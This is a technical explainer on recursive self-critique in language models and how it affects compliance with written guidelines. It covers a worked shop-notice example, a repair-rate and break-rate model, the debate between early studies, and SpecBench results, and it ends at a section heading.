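# Recursive self-critique and guideline compliance in language models

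## What does it mean for a model to check its own answer against a guideline?

In recursive self-critique, a language model writes an answer, looks for faults in it, rewrites it, and repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. People apply this method to arithmetic, computer code and prose. When the faults are departures from a written guideline, the aim is an answer that complies with it.

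A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. The context is everything the model can draw on while it writes, including the prompt, earlier messages and its own output so far. When a model checks its own answer, it usually has no separate memory of having written the draft. The draft is part of the context, along with an instruction to criticise it.

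A guideline is a written document that an answer must follow. Some researchers call it a specification, policy, rubric or constitution. A rule is one requirement in a guideline that can be checked separately, so "reply politely and in under 100 words" contains two rules.

### The loop

In a self-critique loop, the model first receives the task and the guideline and writes a draft answer. A second prompt asks the same model for a critique, which compares the draft with the guideline and lists any violations. A third prompt asks for a revision that fixes them. One critique followed by one revision makes a round. The loop may stop after a fixed number of rounds, when something outside the model, such as a test program, accepts the answer, or when a critique reports no violations. The last condition ends the loop too early if the critique missed a violation.

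Suppose a shop wants a notice about a faulty kettle, under five rules. The notice may have at most 30 words. It must not use the word "guarantee". It must end with "Thank you for your patience." Its tone must be calm and plain. And if it asks customers to send anything back, it must make clear who pays the postage. The model drafts this:

> Some Alder kettles sold in May have a loose lid. Please post yours back to us; we will pay the postage. We guarantee a replacement within ten working days. Thank you for your patience.

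According to the critique, "guarantee" breaks the second rule and everything else is in order. The revision changes the third sentence to "We will send a replacement within ten working days." But the new sentence is one word longer than the old one, which brings the draft from 34 words to 35.

| Rule | Draft | Critique of the draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30 words | Broken (34) | "Kept" | Broken (35) |
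| No "guarantee" | Broken | "Broken" | Kept |
| Closing phrase | Kept | "Kept" | Kept |
| Calm, plain tone | Kept | "Kept" | Kept |
| Postage, if a return is requested | Kept | "Kept" | Kept |

The notice is better but still not compliant, because the critique missed a violation. A round can also fail after a correct critique if the revision doesn't fix the reported violation. The revision can also break a rule that the draft followed. This is more likely after a false alarm, when the critique reports a violation that doesn't exist, because the model then tries to change something that was fine.

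The repair rate is the probability that one round turns a non-compliant answer, taken as a whole, into a compliant one, and the break rate is the probability that it does the reverse. The round on the kettle notice was neither a repair nor a break, because the notice was non-compliant both before and after it.

### Recursive criticism and improvement

The term "recursive" in "recursive self-critique" goes back to *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023), which called its method recursive criticism and improvement (RCI). Its example of a critique prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the revision prompt was "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". Neither prompt refers to a guideline, so the model had to determine what counted as a problem.

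They were mainly interested in agents, models that take actions as well as write text. They tested RCI on 55 tasks from MiniWoB++, a set of small simulated web pages on which the agent must, for instance, tick the right boxes or forward an email. The model (GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 on some tasks) first wrote a plan, criticised it and rewrote it, and one such pass was enough for most tasks. It then turned each step of the plan into an action, adjusted the action to the current state of the page, and, if necessary, reworded it to match one of a few command formats that the software could execute. This last stage most resembles guideline compliance, because the formats were exact rules, software could detect a mismatch, and the rewording continued until the command was executable or the attempts ran out. Removing this stage cut the success rate on the simpler tasks by 60%.

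The results were strong for early 2023. Average success was 37 percentage points above the best earlier results from supervised learning, which trains on human demonstrations, and 27 points above the best from reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards. One earlier system, CC-Net, scored higher, but it learned from 2.4 million demonstrations, while Kim and colleagues put two or three per task into the prompt.

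They also tried RCI on eight sets of reasoning questions, with at most two rounds per question. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 77.95% to 85.43%, and it rose on the other seven sets as well. But the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so a correct answer was never revised into a wrong one. When they took the answer key away, GSM8K accuracy fell to 72.83%, below the starting point, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, dropped from 64.56% to 46.06%. Accuracy ended lower than it began on seven of the eight sets, though on some only slightly.

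Even for web tasks, the right amount of critique depended on the task. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) reports a test of different loop counts for RCI. The agent always succeeded at clicking a named button with no explicit critique of the plan, but its success rate fell to between 84% and 92% with one critique. One critique mostly helped on a task with checkboxes, and it remained the general recommendation.

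Self-Refine, which appeared in the same month as RCI, uses a similar loop with more specific feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used self-critique against written principles in 2022 to produce training data.

### Help from outside the model

The two GSM8K results differ only in the information available to the loop from outside the model. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call revision without any external feedback intrinsic self-correction. This report calls it unaided self-correction. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) classifies external feedback as coming from people, tools or other models.

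Putting the guideline into the context does not turn unaided self-correction into the aided kind. The guideline describes a compliant answer, and the model must still work out whether this particular draft is one. A message that the kettle notice has 35 words against a limit of 30 would be outside feedback, because it identifies the fault. With that message in the context, the model might well arrive at a version such as this one, which has 25 words and keeps all five rules:

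> Some Alder kettles sold in May have a loose lid. Please post yours back at our expense for a replacement. Thank you for your patience.

An ordinary program could produce the message about the word count. Such a program is a deterministic checker, meaning it always returns the same verdict for the same answer. It can check the word limit, the banned word and the closing phrase, but not tone. The postage rule is only partly checkable this way. A program could search for the word "postage", but it would wrongly reject the last version, which satisfies the rule with "at our expense". For rules like tone and postage, researchers usually use a model judge, a language model that assesses whether an answer complies.

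Deterministic checkers also make mistakes, mostly over formatting. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe an email that must end with a sentence about liking cake. If the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. They therefore report a second, looser score, for which the checker also tests the answer after removing such marks or the first or last line. This looser check may wrongly pass an overlong answer, because removing a line can bring it within the length limit.

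Model judges are noisier. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three of them grade identical answers. The share of answers that passed every rule shifted by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge, though the judges ranked the 14 tested models almost identically. Any two judges agreed on 94–96% of individual verdicts, but about 90% of the rules that reached a judge passed, so two judges would agree on about 85% of those by chance. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge with human annotators and reported an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means no missed cases and no false ones.

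These weaknesses are hard to avoid because many real guidelines consist largely of rules that no program can check. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of the instructions that coding agents work under, deterministic checks alone settled 13.3% of verdicts, and a model judge helped decide the rest. In the critique step of a self-critique loop, the model acts as the judge of its own answer.

### Measuring compliance

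Much of the research on compliance uses rules that programs can check, because the scores are easy to compute and reproduce. The standard test is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues built at Google in 2023. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules from a list of 25 types. The list includes word limits, forbidden words and required closing phrases, which correspond directly to three of the five kettle rules.

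Zhou and colleagues measure rule-level compliance, the share of all rules that a model's answers follow, and joint compliance, the share of answers that follow every rule. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.57% on rule-level compliance and 76.89% on joint compliance. The kettle revision raised rule-level compliance from three rules in five to four in five, but joint compliance stayed at zero because the answer still broke one rule.

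Frontier models now score near the top of IFEval. Six leading systems scored between 90.9% and 94.8% in a comparison Alibaba Cloud published with its Qwen3.5 models, and *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives 94.0% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Part of this reflects practice on familiar kinds of rule. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of rule. They built a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types across 300 prompts. One new rule requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. By November 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was 83.3%.

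IFBench prompts contain at most two rules. Real guidelines are longer, and length matters more than one might expect. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, and failures are independent, it follows all *n* rules with probability *pⁿ*.

| Compliance with each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

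A model that keeps each of 20 rules 95% of the time thus produces a fully compliant answer only about 36% of the time. To produce one 90% of the time, it would need to keep each rule about 99.5% of the time. Small changes in per-rule compliance from a self-critique loop therefore have larger effects on full compliance. Raising compliance with each rule from 95% to 97% would raise full compliance from 36% to 54%, and lowering it to 93% would cut full compliance to 23%.

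Real rules vary in difficulty, and a model can't follow all of them together more often than it follows the hardest one. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates on individual rules: 100% for avoiding commas, 95% for avoiding forbidden words, 73% for a sentence count and 62% for a specific character count. If a guideline included that character count, GPT-4o would follow the whole guideline at most 62% of the time, however few other rules it contained.

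The assumption that rules fail independently is also an approximation. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on sets of one to twelve rules, all with deterministic checkers. With eight rules, the models kept about 41% of individual rules and satisfied all eight 5.7% of the time. She finds that failures on pairs of rules are nearly independent, but multiplying the individual rates for eight rules predicts joint compliance below 0.1%, which is far too low for these pooled averages. Averaging strong models with weak ones explains some of the gap, and Vasileva also notes that failures cluster more in some models than in others. The prediction is closer for the tasks from Xu and colleagues that depend on tone, audience and scope. Models kept 90.6% of the rules on those tasks, which had 6.8 rules on average. Independence would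 predict about 51% joint compliance, and the actual average was about 64%.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports a test of 231 pairs of instructions, of which 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. About 12% of the remaining pairs failed far more often than the failure rates of the individual instructions would predict. The only safe way to learn how often a model follows every rule in a particular guideline is therefore to count the answers that do.

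## When should a second look help, and why did early studies disagree?

A model criticising its own draft has no more information than when it wrote it. If the second look helps, it is because criticising is a different task from writing. Checking a draft can be easier than writing one, the model can consider the rules one at a time, and each round uses more computation. None of these advantages holds for every guideline.

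### Reasons to expect a gain

Checking is easier than writing when the check can be split into small questions. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to name some politicians born in New York. A model has to recall suitable people to write the list, but it can check the list by asking one simple question about each name. Many rules in a guideline can be checked in the same way. For example, a model can check whether a notice about a kettle contains the word "guarantee" without rethinking the whole notice.

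The advantage disappears when the natural way to check an answer is to produce it again. *S²R* (2025), a paper on training models to verify their own work, reports that models tend to check a solution by solving the problem again, even when instructed not to. On 500 mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 caught more errors but raised more false alarms when it checked without solving again. It recognised 78% of wrong answers and 77% of right ones, compared with 67% and 87% when it checked by solving again. Word limits pose a similar problem, because a model that miscounts while writing may well miscount while checking.

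A critique can also focus on one rule at a time, whereas a draft has to satisfy every rule at once. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) measured how much a specific critique matters. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with critiques that named the phrases to change, 31.2 with generic critiques, and 0 when it revised without a critique. For making computer code faster, the three scores were much closer together, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

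Considering the rules separately helps less when they interact, because the revision still has to satisfy all of them. In the kettle notice, the fix for a banned word made an already overlong text one word longer. Madaan and colleagues saw a similar problem when models invented acronyms, where a new version could improve in one respect and get worse in another. They had the model score each quality and used the scores to choose a version.

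A developer can also use computation in other ways. Huang and colleagues compared two of them on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, using GPT-3.5. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Taking the most common of nine answers raised accuracy to 88.2%. When three copies of the model criticised one another's answers over two rounds, which also took nine answers, accuracy reached only 83.0%. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't suit open-ended outputs such as shop notices. For open-ended outputs, Madaan and colleagues compared one refined output with four fresh ones from ChatGPT, and human judges preferred the refined output to all four.

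More computation does not help if the draft and the critique rest on the same misunderstanding. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that revision may then rephrase an error instead of correcting it, and that the error can survive several rounds while the wording improves. For example, a model that interprets "calm and plain" as allowing exclamation marks will use them in its draft and then approve them in its critique.

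### The two-rate model

Whether a round helps on balance depends on how often it repairs an answer and how often it breaks one. Let *p* be the share of answers that comply before the round, *r* the repair rate and *b* the break rate. Of the compliant answers, a share 1 − *b* stay compliant. Of the non-compliant answers, a share *r* become compliant. Compliance after the round is therefore

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

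The change from *p* is (1 − *p*)*r* − *pb*, or repairs minus breaks. Compliance stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

*L* = *r* / (*r* + *b*)

Each round multiplies the distance between compliance and its limit, *p* − *L*, by 1 − *r* − *b*. If *r* + *b* is less than 1, compliance moves steadily towards *L* from whichever side it starts. A round helps only while *p* is below *L*.

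Take two loops that both start from drafts with 80% compliance:

| Rates | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.42, *b* = 0.05 | 80.0% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| *r* = 0.10, *b* = 0.12 | 80.0% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 61.8% | 45.5% |

Out of 100 drafts, 80 are compliant and 20 are not. On average, the first loop breaks 4 of the compliant drafts and repairs 8.4 of the others. The second loop breaks 9.6 and repairs 2. It breaks more drafts than it repairs, even though its rates are similar (12% and 10%), because there are four times as many compliant drafts as non-compliant ones.

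The same loop can help one set of drafts and harm a better one. If the drafts in the first example had started at 95% compliance, one round would have lowered it to about 92%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that the repair rate has to be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the break rate, where *p* is the share of answers that are already right. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of answers are already right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a loop that breaks more than one right answer in 19 leaves fewer right answers than it started with, even if it repairs every wrong one.

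With long guidelines, joint compliance is low, so self-critique can help even if its repair rate is lower than its break rate. At 36%, the earlier figure for a 20-rule guideline, the repair rate only has to be just over half the break rate. But long guidelines also make repairs rarer and breaks more common. A round counts as a repair only if the revised answer satisfies all 20 rules. And if a revision has an independent 1% chance of breaking each rule that the draft kept, it will spoil about 18% of fully compliant answers.

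The repair and break rates depend on both the critique and the revision. Suppose the loop revises an answer only if the critique flags a violation. A repair rate of 0.42 could then mean that the critique flags 60% of non-compliant answers and the revision fixes 70% of those. A break rate of 0.05 could mean that the critique wrongly flags 25% of compliant answers and the revision makes 20% of those non-compliant. A more lenient critique lowers both rates, so self-bias, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly, can prevent harmful revisions as well as useful ones.

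### Are the rates constant?

The formula holds exactly, by definition, for a single round. Predicting later rounds requires assuming that *r* and *b* stay the same from round to round.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation and tested that assumption. They estimated the rates from a single round, predicted the whole accuracy curve, and compared it with the results of five real rounds. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight sets of tasks, one of which was IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. The predicted curves were close to the observed ones. For Llama 3 8B, the two rates hardly changed over the rounds, and accuracy settled at the same level whether the researchers set the starting accuracy at 0%, 100% or in between.

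Their set-up suited the assumption, though. Each round repeated the question with only the latest answer in the context, and the model wrote no critique. Self-Refine, by contrast, keeps all earlier drafts and critiques in the prompt, so the context in its third round is rather different from that in its first.

The average repair rate can also fall between rounds even if the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose half of the non-compliant answers have an 80% chance of repair and the other half have a 4% chance. The first round repairs 42% of them. Most of the remaining answers are ones with a 4% chance, so the second round repairs only about 17% of the remainder. A forecast based on the first round alone would therefore be too optimistic.

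Other experiments have found drift. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in open-ended generation, early rounds corrected many errors, but changes from right to wrong became more frequent as revisions accumulated. In multiple choice, models rarely overturned a wrong first answer. In both formats, accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became less and less able to recognise correct answers that stayed in the loop, although the loop still corrected more answers than it made wrong. Selection may explain part of this decline, because a correct answer stays in the loop only if the model has already rejected it.

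The rates also depend heavily on the set-up, so Reitich argues against treating them as properties of a model. He had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that it had written and that passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them (7.8%). He then repeated the revision with the same programs, tests and core instruction, but added material from a second model, Mistral, to the prompt. This time Llama 3.2 broke 100 (28.0%).

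Newer models still both correct errors and introduce new ones when they review their answers. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation should change a recommendation based on it. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 and introduced 10 new errors, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so its score rose by only one point even though it changed many choices. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) notes that models also vary substantially on RefineBench, a benchmark of refinement.

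### Why strong models have less to gain

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, arrived at the two-rate model independently. They call *r* the error correction rate and *b* the error introduction rate, and recommend another round only when *r*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is equivalent to *p* < *L*.

They tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Only the three models that avoided a loss had break rates below 0.5%.

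The 0.5% threshold shouldn't be applied to guidelines without checking *p*. At 95% accuracy, a loop that breaks 0.5% of correct answers has to repair 9.5% of wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling. At 36% joint compliance, a loop with the same repair rate could break about one compliant answer in six without lowering compliance. The general condition is the ratio of the two rates, and the 0.5% figure is specific to these models and tasks.

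Liu and Meng also changed the break rate on purpose. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini broke 2% of its right answers and its accuracy fell by 6.2 points. That loss must have built up over several rounds, since a 2% break rate can lower accuracy by at most two points per round. With a prompt that put verification before revision, the break rate fell to zero, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Liu and Meng suggest that real gains need a higher repair rate, which probably has to come from training.

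Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, looked at the repair rate and reported what he calls the accuracy-correction paradox, in which the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Three models each solved 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and then reviewed their wrong answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Repaired | Repair rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
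| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 | 16.7% (6–35%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 | 26.8% (20–34%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 | 29.1% (22–37%) |

Li explains the paradox by proposing that a stronger model makes fewer but deeper errors. Most of DeepSeek-Chat's errors were in problem setup or logic, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The models classified their own errors, and the paradox is based on five repairs out of 30. The intervals overlap, so the true repair rates could be equal.

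Even if both models repaired wrong answers at the same rate, the stronger one would have less to gain. Li tested only wrong answers, so his experiment gives no break rates, but the two-rate model shows how many right answers each loop could break before accuracy fell. DeepSeek-Chat repaired five answers, so its accuracy would fall if it broke more than five of its 470 right ones, or 1.1%. GPT-3.5 could break 45 of its 332, or 13.6%. If DeepSeek-Chat had matched GPT-3.5's repair rate, its limit would have risen only to about 1.7%, so its high starting accuracy matters far more than the difference in repair rates.

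Li found that Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected 29.1% of them, which suggests that a model can repair an error without first noticing it. The two figures come from separate prompts. The correction prompt contained instructions to check every step and give a corrected solution, so the model may have solved some problems afresh without identifying what had gone wrong. A loop that revises only after a reported violation would miss such repairs, but it would also leave more right answers unchanged.

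### The early dispute

Madaan and colleagues made the optimistic case in 2023. Self-Refine runs for up to four rounds, with a few worked examples in each prompt and no extra training. They tried it on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average improvement of about 20 points. Four of the tasks show the range:

| Task and measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained writing, coverage of required concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
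| Faster code, programs improved | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Dialogue, replies preferred | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Arithmetic, problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The dialogue figures look more dramatic than they are because they come from head-to-head comparisons, in which the scores for the original and revised replies add up to 100. GPT-4's apparent jump of 49 points means that judges preferred the revised reply about three times in four.

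Arithmetic scores barely changed because ChatGPT found almost no errors when it critiqued its answers. For 94% of the problems, its feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed refinements of code and arithmetic. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. Only 6% failed because the model carried out good feedback badly.

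Constrained writing is the task closest to guideline compliance, because the model has to use 20 to 30 given concepts in a text and each concept is in effect one rule. Average coverage across the three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7 over three rounds. Each gain was roughly half the one before, which is how a loop with steady rates approaches its limit. Oddly, GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, started with the lowest score.

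Huang and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, published the pessimistic case later that year. They began with the use of correct answers as a stopping rule, which had produced the gains on reasoning questions that Kim and colleagues reported for RCI. They ran the loop for up to two rounds, with and without the answer key:

| Task and model | Draft | With answer key | Without answer key |
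|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

In the two-rate model, using the answer key makes *b* zero, because the loop never revises a right answer. Accuracy then approaches *r*/*r*, or 100%, for any repair rate above zero. Even replacing each wrong answer with a guess would improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues confirmed the effect in experiments, where accuracy rose towards 100% when the loop revised only wrong answers.

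Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one round. Reitich calculated from these totals that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, a break rate of 4% to 9%. It could have repaired any number of the nine wrong answers, so the published scores don't constrain the repair rate.

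Huang and colleagues tried other wordings for the critique prompt, in case the loss came from a prompt that presumes a fault, but none raised accuracy. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with a prompt that asked for any serious problems, but only to 58.0% with one that asked whether the answer was correct. The second prompt still lowered the same model's accuracy from 64.0% to 24.0% on CommonsenseQA.

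Their second objection concerned constrained writing, and it bears directly on guidelines. The first prompt in Self-Refine had not clearly said that the text must include all the concepts. The feedback prompt had asked the model to find the missing ones. The loop was therefore partly a way of delivering an instruction late. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt, "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes *ALL* of the above concepts", and ran the task again with GPT-3.5:

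| Version | Draft (1 call) | After self-critique (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| As Madaan and colleagues published it | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Rerun with the original prompts | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Rerun with the requirement in the first prompt | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Adding one sentence to the first prompt improved the text more than six extra calls to the model did. When the prompt already included that sentence, the self-critique loop made the text worse.

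The two-rate model can explain why the same critique raised coverage in one rerun and lowered it in the other. If the loop's limit lies between 61.1% and 75.1%, the loop will raise coverage in weak drafts and lower it in strong ones. Seven calls make one draft and three rounds. If the rates are steady, the two results together imply a limit of about 69%, with each round restoring about 15% of the missing concepts and losing about 7% of those present. This is only an illustration, because two results will always fit two unknown rates, and the concepts missing from a good draft are probably harder to add. But it shows that a critique of the same quality can help weak drafts and harm good ones.

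This evidence covers one task and one model from 2023, so it doesn't show that self-critique fails for guidelines in general. Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They thought models might do better at judging style or safety, because a model can often recognize an inappropriate reply even when it can't find an error in a proof.

Kamoi and colleagues then reviewed the wider literature up to May 2024. They found no major study in which a prompted model improved its own best draft on general tasks without outside help. The apparent exceptions had used correct answers or weak first prompts. Some of Self-Refine's drafting prompts contained examples with wrong labels, while its critique and revision prompts had suitable instructions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the first prompt hadn't told the model to avoid harmful content, so the first drafts were easy to improve.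 The survey found that self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, with large amounts of training data, or on tasks that are unusually easy to check. Constrained writing is one such task, because it is easy to check whether a given word is in the text.

Kamoi and colleagues also pointed out that the two sides were often answering different questions. One is whether a model can improve on the best draft it could have written, and another is whether the final output beats what other methods produce. A weak first prompt invalidates an experiment on the first question but matters less for the second, provided the other methods are strong.

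Positive results continued to appear. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, found that repeated instructions improved answers round by round until performance settled, both in question answering and in making replies more ethical. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports gains with fair prompts and a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, since Huang and colleagues had used zero for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 and still saw losses.

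By 2025, researchers were studying how the losses occur. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, tested ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models on one simple task and three complex ones. When asked to correct themselves on simple factual questions, the models wavered in both their intermediate stages and their final answers, and the wording of the request biased the result. On complex tasks, the models made errors that resembled human cognitive biases. Repeating the original question after the request reduced the problem, as did further training on a few examples. The benefit of repeating the question fits Huang and colleagues' earlier explanation that a critique prompt adds text for the model to respond to and can draw it away from the original task.

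### What a reported gain has to show

The first prompt must state every rule that the critique will use, and state it just as clearly. Otherwise the result may only measure the effect of leaving a rule out. A developer who finds that self-critique helps should try moving the critique's instructions into the drafting prompt, which takes one call instead of several.

The loop must not use correct answers, either to critique a response or to decide when to stop. A deterministic checker, such as a word counter, is also outside help, but unlike an answer key, it will be available when the system is in use. If a loop works with a word counter, that is a useful result about the model and the counter together, but it isn't evidence that the model can count its own words.

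Self-critique must be compared with sampling several fresh drafts using equal computation. A draft, a critique and a revision take three calls, so the sampling method should get three calls too. If 80% of drafts comply and failures are independent, at least one of three drafts will comply 99.2% of the time. The true figure will be lower because real drafts tend to fail in the same places. The compliant draft also has to be identified. If the self-critique loop has a checker, the sampling method should use the same one to choose a draft. If neither method has a checker, the model has to choose, and its errors of judgement affect both methods.

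Finally, a study should report both rates and the number of answers behind each, because one of the rates is often based on very few cases, like the 30 errors from DeepSeek-Chat. Measuring the rates requires scoring the same answers before and after the round by the same standard, which can't be the model's own critique. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for example by how accurately it detects errors.

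With both rates and *p*, a developer can decide whether to use a review step. Reitich tried this with a step in which Llama 3.2 solved arithmetic problems again after seeing Mistral's solutions. The rates from two samples of problems predicted that the step would lower accuracy on a third, so he skipped it. Averaged over the three choices of test sample, accuracy was 84.9% without the step and 64.9% with it.

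## How much does compliance rise when the model has the rules?

In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what self-critique adds when the model has every rule from the start. They built SpecBench, a benchmark with a separate guideline for each of five uses of a model: biochemical procedures, children's stories, software code, health education and travel plans. The five guidelines contain 103 rules in total, and each guideline has 300 prompts, for a total of 1,500 prompts.

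About half of the rules are safety rules, which limit what an answer may contain. The others are behavioural rules, which cover things such as format, purpose and level of detail. A typical one requires a story to open with an engaging action or question and avoid "Once upon a time". Two-thirds of the prompts try to get the model to break a safety rule, and Zhang and colleagues disguised these prompts with tactics from real attempts to manipulate chatbots. The safety results therefore reflect how well the model resists trickery as well as whether it follows rules in ordinary cases.

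### The SpecBench score

A model judge, GPT-4.1, marks each rule as kept, broken or irrelevant to the answer. The score of one answer is

*s* = (1 − *R*)(0.3 + 0.7*B*)

where *R* is 1 if the answer breaks any safety rule and 0 if it breaks none, and *B* is the share of relevant behavioural rules that it keeps. An answer that keeps all the safety rules and eight of ten behavioural rules scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If it also breaks one safety rule, it scores 0. The score of a model is the average over all prompts, as a percentage.

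This average gives partial credit, so it doesn't measure joint compliance, which requires an answer to follow every rule. The answer that scores 0.86 breaks two rules, and an answer that follows every safety rule but no behavioural rule scores 0.3.

To check the judge, three annotators marked 1,200 of the answers, giving 24,720 verdicts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.86. The annotators' score for an answer differed from the judge's by 6.1 points on average. This is about as large as some of the gains below, but such errors mostly cancel out over 1,500 prompts unless the judge consistently scores too high or too low.

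### Fifteen rounds of self-critique

Zhang and colleagues ran Self-Refine for 15 rounds on two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both the first prompt and the critique step included the rules, so a gain couldn't come from introducing a rule only at the critique step. Huang and colleagues had found that flaw in the constrained-writing test. The last column counts tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model produces.

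| Model and method | Answers that keep all safety rules | Behavioural rules kept | Score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, one draft | 64.3% | 70.6% | 51.03 | 946 |
| Best of 15 drafts | 64.2% | 75.3% | 53.21 | 14,231 |
| Self-Refine | 67.2% | 77.6% | 57.97 | 37,626 |
| Thinking mode | 70.0% | 73.8% | 57.32 | 1,550 |
| Thinking mode with Align3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 62.92 | 1,832 |
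| Llama 3.1 8B, one draft | 56.9% | 66.0% | 44.54 | 798 |
| Best of 15 drafts | 57.2% | 71.9% | 47.71 | 12,205 |
| Self-Refine | 52.8% | 43.5% | 35.16 | 34,199 |

Self-Refine raised Qwen's score by 6.94 points and lowered Llama's by 9.38. Most of Llama's loss was in the behavioural rules. It followed 66% of them before the loop and 43% after. The revisions must have broken rules that the drafts had kept, because Llama's score would have stayed near its initial 44.54 if the critiques had only overlooked violations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama's score fell because it writes less well and because the loop keeps revising a single draft without an outside score to reject bad revisions.

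*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) reports a similar split with newer models. Each model turned a description of a program into a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It then judged its work against the description and could revise it up to 25 times. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 13.2 points, while Qwen3-Coder-30B lost 2.3. Both results suggest that a loop needs a fairly capable model, though two pairs of models are too few to show which ability matters.

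### What the tokens could have bought

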